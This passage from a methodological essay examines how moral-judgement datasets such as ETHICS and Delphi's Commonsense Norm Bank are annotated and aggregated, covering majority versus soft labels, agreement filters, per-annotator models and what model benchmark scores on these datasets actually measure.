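| 50% and 60% | 385 |

The second row is the earlier example, in which people in the majority don't know they are in it. Halving the difference between the shares roughly quadruples the number of annotators needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

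These numbers are minimums because the formula's approximation is rough for small groups. A common correction raises 17 to about 25 and 36 to about 45. With the 20 answers per item in each condition that Balagopalan and colleagues collected, a test would detect a shift from 50% to 80% only a little more than half the time.

### Testing many cases at once

If the researcher tests 200 cases separately at the 5% level, about ten will look significant even if the wording makes no difference. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a case needs a *p*-value below 0.00025. With the same formula, distinguishing 50% from 80% then takes 93 annotators per wording instead of 36.

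A pilot can usually tolerate a few false alarms, since its purpose is to find cases worth rereading. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged cases. For a limit of 10%, the researcher sorts the 200 *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with 0.10 × *k*/200. She finds the largest *k* whose *p*-value is at or below its threshold, then flags that case and every case before it. If the thirtieth *p*-value is 0.014, it passes, because its threshold is 0.015. If no later one passes, she flags 30 cases and should expect no more than about three false alarms.

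With very small samples, no result can stay significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) had this problem in *Same Target, Different Basins*, which compares training methods on image labels. Each comparison had five paired runs, so the smallest *p*-value their test could produce was 0.031. After correction for 12 comparisons, no result could be significant, even when all five pairs differed in the same direction.

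### What three to five labels can show

Moral datasets typically have three to five labels per example, which is too few to tell which examples depend on the wording. If three annotators see each wording and the two groups give unanimous but opposite verdicts, an exact test still gives *p* = 0.10, so no example can reach the 5% level. With five per wording, the test detects a shift from 50% to 90% in the share of annotators giving a verdict about 12% of the time. Researchers can still learn whether the average verdict shifted, if enough different people took part.

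The practical solution is to divide the budget unevenly between the pilot and the full dataset. In the pilot, the researcher can collect 40 or 50 answers per case under each wording, for one or two hundred cases. She can then collect three to five answers per case for the full dataset, using the wording she chooses.

A majority vote among three annotators also hides how contested the examples are. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) had three people choose the preferable action in 100 everyday dilemmas and settled disagreements by majority vote. For one set of decisions, each pair of annotators agreed on 65% to 68% of the dilemmas, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.32. Since there were two possible actions, about half of the final labels were decided by a vote of two to one. The same people reached a kappa of 0.92 when judging what would benefit the person described, so they could follow the dilemmas well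 enough, and their disagreement about the right action probably came mostly from the moral question.

### How a vote changes the target

A designer can choose her question carefully and still change what the labels measure when she combines the answers. If she asks annotators for their own view and keeps the majority label, each label records whether most of these annotators called the act wrong, even though none of them had to guess what others think.

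This can be an advantage. If people misjudge what others think, as in that example, a vote over the views of a representative pool is the better way to find out what most people think. But if she chose the own-view question to capture the range of opinion, the vote discards that range.

The vote also distorts the probability that a model learns. When a share η of annotators call an act wrong, an odd number *n* of randomly drawn annotators will produce the majority label "wrong" with probability

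$$M_n(\eta) = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\,\eta^k (1-\eta)^{n-k}.$$

For η = 0.6 and five votes, this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 0.68. The table shows the target for other shares and numbers of votes.

| Share calling the act wrong (soft-label target) | 3 votes | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
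| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With soft labels, the training target is the value in the first column regardless of how many people vote, and more votes only make the estimate more precise. With majority labels, more votes push the target towards 0 or 1. If a team raised its votes per example from 5 to 101 to improve quality, the model would learn to be almost certain about an act that 40% of people accept.

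Majority voting can change a model's yes-or-no answers even though it never moves the target for a single text across one half. A model can't tell every text apart, so it learns an average for similar texts. Suppose it treats a group of sentences as alike, and 60% of annotators condemn each sentence in three-quarters of the group, while 10% condemn each of the rest. The average soft label is 0.475, so the model answers "not wrong". With five-vote majority labels, the average is 0.514, and it answers "wrong" to all of them.

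*Dealing with Disagreements* points out that majority labels are also inconsistent across similar texts, because two sentences that contain the same phrase may be judged by different annotators and receive opposite majorities. With η = 0.6 and five votes per sentence, two equivalent sentences receive different labels 43% of the time.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) presents the choice between hard and soft labels as a problem in social choice theory, which studies rules for turning individual preferences into collective decisions. Some of these rules give more weight to annotators judged reliable. Without an answer key, researchers usually estimate reliability from how often an annotator agrees with the others. On moral questions, a consistent dissenter would then be outvoted and also have her later votes count for less.

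### Evidence on soft labels

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained otherwise identical classifiers on soft labels and on majority labels, using datasets on logical inference between sentences, politeness, and hard-to-classify images. On all three, soft labels brought the models' outputs closer to the share of annotators who chose each label. Accuracy rose from 51.75% to 55.30% on the inference data, which had 100 annotators per item, and was about the same on the other two. Singh and colleagues report an average 32% reduction in the mismatch with annotators, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but their results imply reductions of 32% for images, 13% for inference and 16% for politeness, which average about 20%.

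Soft labels from a few votes are noisy. If 60% of people condemn an act, five annotators will produce a share of exactly 0.6 only about 35% of the time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested training on one annotator's answer per example, drawn again on every pass through the data. They prove that this has the same expected loss as training on the shares, so the target doesn't change. When they limited each image to between 5 and 50 votes, the models trained on individual answers matched the full set of annotators somewhat better than those trained on the shares. With all the votes, the two methods performed alike, and both did much better than majority labels. The advantage with fewer votes comes from five runs on pictures of animals and vehicles, but it suggests a simple option for moral datasets that have five labels per example.

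Results on contested language are less uniform. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. A model trained on soft labels detected 70.6% of the implicit ones, while a model trained on majority labels detected 60.8%. Annotators often disagree about these cases, so a majority vote tends to label them as containing no enthymeme. The two models had different training objectives, so the gain may not come entirely from the labels.

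By contrast, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found limited gains in detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Training on soft labels or on individual annotators' labels changed which comments the models got right more than it improved the overall match with annotators. The soft-label models were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at telling contested comments from unanimous ones. Asking large language models for a vote count, or for one annotator's likely answer, did not consistently help either.

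### Keeping annotators separate

A soft label records how many annotators dissented but not who they were. A model can keep that information if it learns a separate target for each annotator *a*,

$$\eta_{q,a}(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid x,\ q,\ a),$$

and leaves the combining until the end. *Dealing with Disagreements* tested this on 27,665 social media posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, labelled by 18 annotators, with about three labels per post. All the annotators shared one BERT model, but each had their own output layer, which training adjusted only on the posts that this person had labelled. To classify a new post, the model predicted all 18 answers and took a vote.

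This approach reached an F1 score of 59.5 in predicting the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. F1 balances false alarms against missed cases, and 100 is perfect. Training 18 separate models gave only 53.5, presumably because some annotators had labelled too few posts. On six emotion-labelling tasks the results were mixed, and the shared model did better after the researchers removed annotators with fewer than about 1,000 labels. Its clearest advantage was in estimating uncertainty, because the spread of its predicted answers tracked actual disagreement among annotators better than the usual confidence measures. A moderation team could use that spread to decide which posts need human review.

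*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user decide whose predicted answers count. Its model learned from 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model predicts how a given person would rate a new comment by combining the text with what it has learned about that person and the groups they belong to. The user specifies a jury, for instance six men and six women. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings, and reports the median jury's result and how often other juries of the same make-up would decide differently.

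Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to compose juries. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors implied by the original dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Using them changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury therefore matters, but there is no independent standard for judging whether the new classifications are better.

Choosing a jury changes the pool *A* after training but not the question *q*. If all the annotators answered "Would most people say it was wrong?", a jury of shop workers would give shop workers' guesses about public opinion. Annotators labelled as few as 20 comments each, so much of what the system attributes to a juror must come from other members of her groups.

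### Recent results, including moral judgements

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which teams predicted both soft labels and individual annotators' answers for sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. The three best systems derived their soft labels from predictions about individuals. For systems built on large language models, examples of an annotator's earlier answers helped much more than age or gender did. Only four of the nine systems ranked on predicting individuals finished above a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer, though some of the others had not entered every dataset. All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether the systems can predict new annotators' answers.

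Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, applied the idea to moral content. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for values such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. Most tweets had three or four sets of labels. Adding a layer for each annotator raised the F1 score on individual answers from 62.6 to 72.8, with the largest gains for authority and purity, but the model did worse than an ordinary one at predicting the combined label. Ren and colleagues explain that some groups of annotators had never labelled the same tweets, so averaging all 23 predictions includes guesses about how people would respond to topics they never saw.

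Part of the gain may reflect labelling habits rather than moral outlook. A simpler version of the model, which learned only how readily each annotator used each label, scored 66.8. It did about as well when the team replaced what it had learned with each annotator's label frequencies. The annotators were also identifying which values a tweet expresses, and two people with the same morality can disagree about that.

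Verdicts on behaviour are closer to moral annotation. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, used 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 commenters on 21,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The task was to predict a commenter's verdict on a new post from other comments the same person had written. Giving the model the five comments most similar to the post worked best, with an accuracy of 71.4% and an F1 score of 62.6, compared with 67.0% and 56.0 with no comments. However, about 70% of all verdicts say that the poster did nothing wrong, so a program that always gave this answer would be nearly as accurate. The higher F1 score suggests that personal information helps somewhat but leaves most of the variation between commenters unexplained.

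Grouping annotators may be a reasonable compromise when each has labelled few examples. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters people who tend to agree and models each cluster. On several subjective tasks, this outperformed both majority labels and separate models of individuals, and it needed less computing. A designer of moral labels should still check who is in each cluster, because people can agree out of shared conviction or because they all skim the text.

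### What to publish with the labels

Anyone who receives only the final labels can't recover the individual answers behind a vote or find out what the annotators were asked. Four kinds of information would let other researchers work out what the labels are meant to measure and, if necessary, change it.

| What to publish | What to include |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | The question, answer options, definitions, examples and any guidance, in the original language and with every revision |
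| Annotator pool | How and where the team recruited people, what it paid them, whom it excluded, and the group information needed for weighting |
| Votes per item | Every individual answer with an anonymous annotator number, including answers to discarded examples |
| Combining rule | The vote or average, the treatment of ties, any weights, and any consensus filter such as the one used for ETHICS |

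The datasets in Leonardelli and colleagues' competition come close to this standard. Each item includes the individual answers, the annotator numbers, and both hard and soft labels, with the annotators' age and gender in a separate file. The list of fields includes the task but not the text of the instruction. Röttger and colleagues published the text of their instructions, along with their full guidelines and labelled data.

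Missing information about annotators also limits later research. Ren and colleagues could not test whether the annotators' habits were related to politics or background because they had no access to the data the dataset's creators had collected on both. A small pool makes releasing such data risky, since a few personal details may identify one of 23 people. The creators can reduce the risk by publishing broad categories, or by sharing the details only with researchers who agree to keep them confidential.

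The individual answers are the most important thing to keep. Anyone with the five votes can later calculate the majority label, the soft label or a weighted average. If only the majority label is published, a "1" could mean three votes out of five or all five.

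## What the ETHICS labels measure

Hendrycks and colleagues published the forms their workers filled in and the agreement rule for each part of ETHICS, so readers can largely work out what the labels measure. The dataset has five parts: justice, virtue ethics, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Workers answered a different question in each part, and some of these were not moral questions.

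### Five tasks and their questions

For most of ETHICS, workers on Mechanical Turk wrote short examples to fit a label, and other workers then relabelled them. The long stories in the commonsense part come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

| Task | What the writers had to produce | Rule for keeping an example | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
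| Justice | Reasonable and unreasonable grounds for treating someone differently, or for claiming to deserve something | 4 of 5 relabellers agree | Whether one can easily imagine an everyday reasonable person saying this in usual circumstances |
| Virtue ethics | Two similar scenes that show two different character traits | All 3 relabellers agree about a trait | Whether the trait fits the character |
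| Deontology | Reasonable and unreasonable excuses for refusing a request, or duties that follow from a role | 4 of 5 relabellers agree | Whether the excuse or duty is plausibly reasonable |
| Utilitarianism | Similar scenes, ranked by how pleasant they are | A majority of 7 relabellers agree with the ranking | Which scene a typical person from the US would find more pleasant |
| Commonsense, short stories | One story in which the narrator does something clearly wrong, and one in which the narrator does not | 4 of 5 relabellers agree | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done it |
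| Commonsense, long stories | Nothing, since the stories are Reddit posts | At least 100 votes, with 95% for one verdict | Whether the forum's voters thought the poster was in the wrong |

Even before anyone relabelled their work, the writers were in effect labelling it by what most people would think. The form for claims about what people deserve told them that "most people should agree" with their labels, and the form for utilitarianism told them not to represent their personal opinions. The appendix doesn't include the form used for relabelling, so it is unclear whether the relabellers gave their own views or guessed at other people's.

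In the justice part, "I deserve the judge giving me community service instead of jail" appears with four different reasons, among them "because I only stole a candy bar" and "because I'm white". The label records whether the claim is reasonable, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as whether an impartial observer could see why an everyday person would make it. That standard is looser than justice, because an observer can understand why somebody feels entitled to something without agreeing. It also has the same mixed meaning as the word "reasonable".

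A virtue label records whether a word fits a person. For the customer who knowingly leaves with too much change, the choices are "prudent", "wise", "awkward", "dishonest" and "resentful". An annotator who thinks the supermarket can bear the loss and the customer did nothing wrong could still choose "dishonest".

The utilitarianism labels rank scenarios by pleasantness and contain no moral judgement. Workers ranked learning of a cancer diagnosis on one's birthday as more pleasant than learning of it on one's wedding day, and nobody in either scenario does anything right or wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for the ranking a typical person from the United States would give, although the pool also included people in Canada and Great Britain. A British worker who followed the instruction was reporting a belief about how Americans would rank the scenarios.

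Workers judged whether an act was wrong only in the commonsense part of ETHICS. Because of the word "clearly", the "clearly wrong" label covers a narrow set of acts, while the other label covers good deeds, neutral acts such as painting a room, and acts that some people would find a little shabby. A model that gives a story a low score therefore predicts only that workers would not call the act clearly wrong.

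The long stories have the strictest agreement rule, but votes on Reddit are not independent answers. The team added the upvotes on each comment with a clear verdict to the count for that verdict. Users could read other comments before voting, and one user could upvote several comments. Counts could be negative, which implies that downvotes reduced them. Suppose comments that blame the poster get 120 upvotes, while comments that defend the poster get 60 upvotes and 56 downvotes. The defence counts for 4 votes, and the story passes with 97% agreement although a third of the upvotes went to comments defending the poster.

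### What the agreement rules let through

Write η for the share of the pool that would label a short story "wrong". A story survives the 4-of-5 rule if at least four relabellers answer "wrong" or at least four answer "not wrong", which happens with probability

$$S(\eta) = \eta^5 + 5\eta^4(1-\eta) + (1-\eta)^5 + 5\eta(1-\eta)^4.$$

If people are evenly split on a story, at least four of five randomly chosen annotators will agree 37.5% of the time (12/32). The story is then kept, but its label is arbitrary because "wrong" and "not wrong" are equally likely. A story that splits people 70/30 is kept 56% of the time, and one that splits them 90/10 is kept 92%.

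The paper does not make clear whether the relabellers also had to match the writer's label. If they did, an evenly split story would be kept only half as often, because four matching answers that contradicted the writer's label would no longer count. Stories with a large majority would be kept about as often as before if the writer agreed with the majority. The table compares the rules for each task. The columns that mention the writer assume that the writer gave the more common answer.

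| Share giving the more common answer | 4 of 5 agree | 4 of 5 agree with the writer | 3 of 3 agree | Majority of 7 agree with the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 19% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 42% | 34% | 28% | 71% |
| 70% | 56% | 53% | 37% | 87% |
| 80% | 74% | 74% | 52% | 97% |
| 90% | 92% | 92% | 73% | 99.7% |

The majority-of-seven rule for utilitarianism is by far the weakest. A ranking that only 30% of people share would pass it about 13% of the time, while four of five relabellers would agree with that ranking only 3% of the time.

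The filter also changes what a model learns about the stories that survive it. Among surviving stories with a given η, the share labelled "wrong" is

$$T(\eta) = \frac{\eta^5 + 5\eta^4(1-\eta)}{S(\eta)}.$$

For η = 0.7, this is about 0.95, compared with 0.84 for a plain majority vote of five. For η = 0.85, it is 0.997. A BERT model gave 99.7% to "I kicked my dog", which is what an ideal model would give if only 85% of the workers had called the act wrong. The true share is presumably higher, but it can't be determined from the model's output.

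These calculations probably understate the labels' reliability, because few of the stories were likely to divide people. Hendrycks and colleagues asked writers for clear cases, avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual posts from the Reddit stories. Suppose workers write 1,000 stories, and 95% of people agree on 800 of them, split 70/30 on another 100, and split evenly on the last 100. The 4-of-5 rule keeps about 782, 56 and 38 of these respectively, so contested stories fall from 20% of the set to 11%. A model that always predicted the more common answer would match about 97.5% of the remaining labels.

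These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unavailable. The paper reports how many examples remained after cleaning but not how many the filter removed, and according to its datasheet, the team did not save the raw data. The individual votes, which would show the real distribution of agreement, are also missing.

Arbitrary labels are probably more common in the hard version of the test set. To build it, Hendrycks and colleagues repeatedly trained two small models on part of the data and picked the remaining examples with the highest loss. Arbitrary labels are hard for any model to predict, so this method tends to select examples that have them. They describe a further round of consensus cleaning for the normal test set but mention none for the hard one.

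### Widespread judgements and what should be

In their abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues describe what models predict as "widespread moral judgments". But they also present the commonsense task as a test of knowledge of what *should be*, in contrast to earlier datasets that test knowledge of what is.

The task definition in ETHICS is an attempt to combine description and prescription. A model has to predict whether, "according to commonsense moral judgments", the narrator clearly should not have acted as he did. Commonsense morality consists of the standards that most people intuitively accept, so the label indicates what people accept and is descriptive in the sense used in ethics.

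The difference has little practical effect for the examples in the dataset. If nearly everyone condemns an act, and nearly everyone knows this, annotators will label it "wrong" whether they are asked about the majority's view, their own view or the act's rightness. A defender of ETHICS can also argue that agreement on such cases is good evidence of moral truth. Few moral claims are more secure than the claim that it is wrong to kick a dog for no reason, and a moral theory that denied it would lose credibility. On this view, a set of uncontroversial cases is the best available sample of moral truths, even though the team collected them as opinions.

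The argument works only if a whole pool of annotators is unlikely to share a mistake. Many US states once allowed compulsory sterilisation on eugenic grounds, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927. American workers of that time might have labelled the earlier sentence about advising Lauren to be sterilised differently, perhaps with enough agreement to pass the filter. A dataset of widely shared judgements can't show which of today's judgements are similarly mistaken.

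The difference between the two descriptions also matters when someone uses the model on cases unlike those in the dataset. "Most people condemn this" and "this is wrong" fit every training label equally well, so training on the labels can't teach a model to follow one rather than the other. If a user asks the trained model about mercy killing, it extrapolates its answer from stories about things like theft and rudeness. The answer isn't an estimate of public opinion on mercy killing, since the model saw no such opinions, and it isn't a moral conclusion that anyone has argued for.

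### Whose judgements the labels are

To check the labels, Hendrycks and colleagues had a second pool of annotators, Mechanical Turk workers in India, label the short stories in the commonsense test set. They took the majority vote of ten workers for each story, breaking ties at random. The votes matched the original labels 93.9% of the time. They write in the main text that this suggests some disagreement across cultures, but in the appendix they attribute many of the mismatches to idioms and misunderstandings.

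The 6.1% gap could understate or overstate the cultural difference. The stories had already been filtered for agreement among workers from English-speaking countries in the West, so the comparison leaves out those on which the first pool itself disagreed. There was also no second group of American workers to show how much two groups from the same culture would differ. In the invented set of 1,000 stories, ten new workers from the original pool would match the surviving labels only about 97% of the time, so perhaps half of the gap would exist without any cultural difference.

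A second test shows a drawback of the filter. The team collected about 1,000 long stories on which Reddit users had split between 40/60 and 60/40, and checked whether models were less certain about these than about clear stories. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model is less certain about a random disputed story than about a random clear one, where 50% is chance. BERT-large scored 58%, ALBERT-xxlarge 56% and RoBERTa-large 69%.

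Weak results are expected from this training data. At least 95% of annotators agreed on each long training story, so its label closely matched the votes, and training never rewarded the models for outputting 0.5 on these stories. Training on disputed stories with soft labels would have rewarded such outputs.

The team's prompts for GPT-3 show how they understood the labels, presenting them as a record of opinion in some tasks and as verdicts in another. For justice and deontology, the prompts asked whether most people would believe a statement is reasonable. For the short commonsense stories, the prompt listed 32 examples marked "wrong" or "not wrong" and did not mention other people.

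In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) took the first reading much further. They told GPT-4 to judge as "a normal (American) person" would, and it got all four answers right in 70% of 100 groups of justice statements from the hard test set. Adding 50 randomly chosen labelled examples to the prompt raised this to 77%, and using the 50 examples most similar to each new statement instead raised it to 86%. Adding only three examples, chosen either way, made no difference.

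The wording of the question had a large effect on the commonsense stories:

| Question to GPT-4 about a typical American's view | Short stories | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| Are the author's actions ethically acceptable? | 95% | Not reported |
| Is the author an "asshole" (the forum's own word)? | Not reported | 60% |
| Did the author do the right thing or the wrong thing? | 78% | 78% |

The meaning of the labels probably explains the gap for the short stories. Someone who paints a room in a friend's favourite colour has done nothing clearly wrong, so "acceptable" gives the expected answer. "The right thing" sets a higher standard, and a model might well answer that a morally neutral act doesn't meet it. For the long stories, GPT-4 seems to have avoided the forum's insult. It was correct on 80% of the posters the forum had cleared but only 50% of those it had condemned.

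Rodionov and colleagues conclude that prompts should state whose perspective the model should take, and that defining the context of the judgements significantly improved performance. Their results support the second claim only indirectly. Every prompt they report for justice and commonsense mentions a normal or typical American, so they never measured the effect of that phrase alone. The commonsense sample also had only 50 examples, so when they report a gap of 17 points, the true gap could easily be 10 or 25.

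They add that the need to name a perspective gives at least pragmatic support to moral relativism. This doesn't follow, because if the labels record what American workers agreed on, a prompt about Americans should score better whether or not any moral truths hold for everyone. The gain from similar examples also supports reading the labels this way, since the examples showed GPT-4 what these workers count as reasonable to say.

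### Current scores

In 2020, the best fine-tuned model on the commonsense part, RoBERTa-large, scored 90.4% on the normal test set and 63.4% on the hard one. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on short commonsense stories with ten kinds of prompt. With each model's best prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 96%, Claude Sonnet 4 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93% and DeepSeek-V3.1 92%. Newer models may score higher, but some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. In the invented set of stories, a perfect predictor of majority opinion would score only 97.5%.

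The same four models did far worse on Scruples, a dataset of real conflicts from the Reddit forum that ETHICS also used. Their best scores were between 59% and 66%. Part of the drop is because Scruples has five possible answers instead of two. Its stories also include the contested conflicts that a 95% rule removes.

Scores also depend on the set-up. In its comparison of datasets, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies between 67% and 84% for six models on 100 commonsense examples from ETHICS. With 100 examples, each figure could be off by about 8 points in either direction, which is not enough to explain the gap from 96%.

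High scores have led to claims that models outperform people. *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022) reports that GPT-3, with a new prompting method, was more accurate than human labellers on a subset of ETHICS, but the team could flip its answers by slightly rewording a story. In a later update, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues found that GPT-4 got most of the reworded stories right. They also report that people who made errors had often misread the stories or had different cultural assumptions.

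An annotator with different cultural assumptions has not necessarily made an error. On a story that splits people 70/30, a careful person who answers honestly matches the surviving label about 68% of the time, while a model that has learned the more common answer matches it 95% of the time. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) describes this effect for any benchmark on which annotators legitimately disagree. A model can learn typical human answers from the training set and then outscore every individual annotator. It does so by predicting the group's answers, which is a useful skill but not a better grasp of ethics.

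### Critiques of the labels

In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random examples from each of the three parts of the dataset that are named after moral theories. Their labels differed from the workers' on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They judged that 17% of the utilitarianism examples and 8% of the deontology examples needed more context to answer. Another 18% of the deontology examples could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible, and so did not test ethics.

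The 19% mismatch doesn't show that the workers were wrong, because philosophers have no special authority on which of two scenes a typical American would find more pleasant. With 100 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%, and Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin don't report how often they agreed with each other. Still, the disagreement appears in the task with the weakest filter, where a majority of seven workers can easily approve a ranking that many people would reverse.

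Missing context is a more serious problem, since Hendrycks and colleagues assume that each text contains everything essential. Two justice statements that GPT-4 was marked wrong on in 2023 show how hard that is to achieve. The dataset labels "I deserve a new hotel room because the other one had one bug" as reasonable, and GPT-4 labeled it unreasonable. As Rodionov and colleagues point out, the answer depends on whether the bug was a housefly or a bed bug. The dataset labels "I deserve a day off because I worked a shift yesterday" as unreasonable. But an observer can see why a tired person would say it, which is all that the published definition of "reasonable" requires. The workers seem to have applied a stricter standard, closer to whether the speaker deserves the day off.

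Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object that the tasks don't measure the theories they are named after. Any serious moral theory addresses rules, consequences and character. Deontologists and rule utilitarians can agree that one should keep a promise and differ only over what justifies the rule, which the deontology examples don't cover. The utilitarianism task rests on the assumption that only pleasure and pain matter, which many utilitarians reject. A high score on the deontology part therefore shows that a model can predict which excuses people accept, not that it reasons like a deontologist.

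ETHICS scores may measure little that is specific to morality. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared chat models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found a correlation of 82.2% for ETHICS. Scores on the mathematics sections of two US college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate with each other about as strongly. The paper classes ETHICS as a test of moral knowledge, separate from tests of how a model tends to behave. On MACHIAVELLI, which records harmful and power-seeking choices in text-based adventure games, the correlation with capabilities was −49.9%. A more capable model is likely to predict moral judgements better, but will not necessarily act on them.

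### How later researchers describe the labels

Thomas and colleagues say that their tests with ETHICS measure agreement with the dataset's labels, not moral grounding. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses 2,000 ETHICS examples to study whether social pressure changes a model's answers, and treats the labels as an "operational normative reference". The study needs the labels only as a fixed reference for measuring those changes, so a reader who disputes some labels can still accept most of the results.

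*Decomposed Trust* (2025) interprets higher accuracy on the short commonsense stories as a sign of "stronger ethical alignment and more reliable moral reasoning". The way the labels were constructed supports neither claim. A model can predict which acts workers call clearly wrong without being disposed to avoid them, and it can make those predictions by recognising familiar phrases instead of reasoning.

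*EALM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changed the questions in ETHICS but kept the answers. It merged the five parts of ETHICS into one set of yes/no questions so that a single model could learn from all of them. Workers had judged whether justice statements were reasonable to say, but the new question was whether a statement was "consistent with the principles of justice". Workers had also ranked pairs of statements by pleasantness, such as building a sandcastle with a nephew and building a single small sandcastle with him. For these pairs, the new question was which statement was "more utilitarian".

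The workers never answered the questions as Yu and colleagues reworded them. Those who ranked the two afternoons on the beach judged which one a typical American would enjoy more. Utilitarianism concerns everyone's well-being, so that ranking alone doesn't determine which afternoon is better on a utilitarian view. The new format is simpler, but a model trained on it still learns to predict answers to the original questions. The same caution applies to the commonsense labels from ETHICS, which were combined with labels from several other datasets in the Commonsense Norm Bank, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) notes.

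## Delphi and the pooling of datasets that asked different questions

ETHICS supplies only about 1% of the Commonsense Norm Bank, the dataset used to train Delphi. Jiang and colleagues took the rest from four other datasets, whose creators had given people different tasks, and converted all the answers into one kind of label. They present Delphi as a description of people's moral judgments. Critics reply that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is passing judgment, regardless of the data it was trained on.

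### From five datasets to one system

Delphi accepts a phrase or question about an act and returns a class (good, discretionary or bad) with a short comment. "Discretionary" means the decision is up to the individual. For "killing a bear" the comment is "it's wrong", and for "killing a bear to save a child" it is "it's okay". Delphi also accepts statements, such as "women cannot be scientists", and returns "agree" or "disagree" with a comment. A third mode compares two acts and picks the more acceptable one, but the team does not consider this mode part of Delphi's intended use.

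The team started with a version of T5-11B, Google's 11-billion-parameter language model, that had already been trained to answer commonsense questions. They then trained it on the Norm Bank to produce the class and the comment as text.

The Norm Bank has 1,670,620 examples, but they come from far fewer human judgments. The team rewrote each act in several forms, such as a phrase, a question, and a version with details of the situation added. An act from Social Chemistry 101, the largest source, can appear in four forms, and one from Moral Stories in six. If every act appears in all its forms, the examples come from roughly 290,000 single acts and 28,000 pairs.

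| Source | What people did | What the label became in the Norm Bank | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Read a short situation, wrote a rule of thumb about it (such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am"), rated the act as good, discretionary or bad, and estimated how many people would agree | The rating became the class. The rule became a statement to agree with, and its reversal a statement to disagree with | 1,449,134 |
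| Moral Stories | Received a rule from Social Chemistry and wrote a story with one act that follows it and one that breaks it | "Good" for the act that follows the rule, "bad" for the other | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Chose the less ethical of two acts. Separately, users of the Reddit forum that ETHICS also drew on gave verdicts on who was in the wrong in real conflicts | A comparison of the two acts. The forum verdicts were not used | 28,296 |
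| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Judged whether a social media post was offensive or lewd, whether its author meant to offend, and which group it targeted | "Bad" if the post was offensive or lewd, otherwise "good" | 28,242 |

Social Chemistry and the Scruples pairs come closest to the rightness question, since people judged acts. In Moral Stories, writers invented acts to follow a rule, and the labels reflect that intention rather than anyone's judgement of the acts. For example, going to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags after failing a test has a favourable label, although most people would probably call it neither good nor bad.

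Workers labelled features of posts for the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and the Delphi team derived moral verdicts from those labels. Under the team's conversion rule, posting a lewd joke is "bad" even if it offends nobody, and posting a harmful lie is "good" if it is neither offensive nor lewd. A designer could defend this rule for detecting abuse, but it reflects the Delphi team's view rather than the workers'.

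Jiang and colleagues did not use two parts of these datasets that would have better suited a description of public opinion. Social Chemistry's estimates of how many people would agree record annotators' beliefs about the size of a majority, and the forum verdicts in Scruples show how a community divided. The paper's list of the Social Chemistry fields that went into Delphi omits the estimates of agreement.

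### What a model learns from the merged labels

When all the labels come from one pool and one question, a model's target is the probability of a label under that question. In a merged dataset, write *s* for the source of an example, and *q*ₛ and *A*ₛ for that source's question and annotator pool. If the model can't tell from the text which source an example came from, its target is a weighted average,

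$$\eta_{\text{pool}}(x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(Y = 1 \mid x,\ q_s,\ A_s),$$

where *P*(*s* | *x*) is the chance that an example with this text comes from source *s*.

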